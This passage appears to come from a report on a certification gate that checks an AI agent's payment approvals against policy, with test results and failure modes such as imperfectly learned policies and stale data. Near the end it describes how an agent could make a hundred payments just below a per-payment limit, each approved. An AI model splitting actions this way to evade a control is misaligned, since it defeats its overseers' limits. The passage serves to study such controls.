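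Suppose the record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 from credit checks but only up to 0.52 from sanctions screens. If only the score is wrong, it could be as high as 0.56, which is acceptable for a credit check. If only the source is wrong, 0.46 is acceptable for a sanctions screen. If both are wrong, the true input could be a score of 0.56 from a sanctions screen, which exceeds the 0.52 limit. Separate certificates for the score and the source would not cover this case, so the gate checks the combinations.

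One test, based on real card transactions, included 6,032 records that were safe as received but unsafe somewhere in T. A check that applied the policy only to the received record allowed all of them, and a language model acting as judge allowed 92%. The gate allowed none of them, yet it still approved 57% of ordinary card transactions without human help.

The other premises can also fail in the gate. When no written policy exists, Delattre and colleagues train a network to imitate the desired decisions. In the same card-transaction test, 8.2% of one such network's certified approvals were unsafe under the real policy. The proofs were valid for the network, but the network had learned the policy imperfectly. The region can also fail to contain the current values, because data more than about ten seconds old often differed from them by more than 0.10. The share of wrong approvals rose from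 1.8% to 7.1% as the system accepted older data.

Each certificate covers one action. If the policy limits each payment but not their total, an agent can make a hundred payments just below the limit, and the gate will correctly approve every one.
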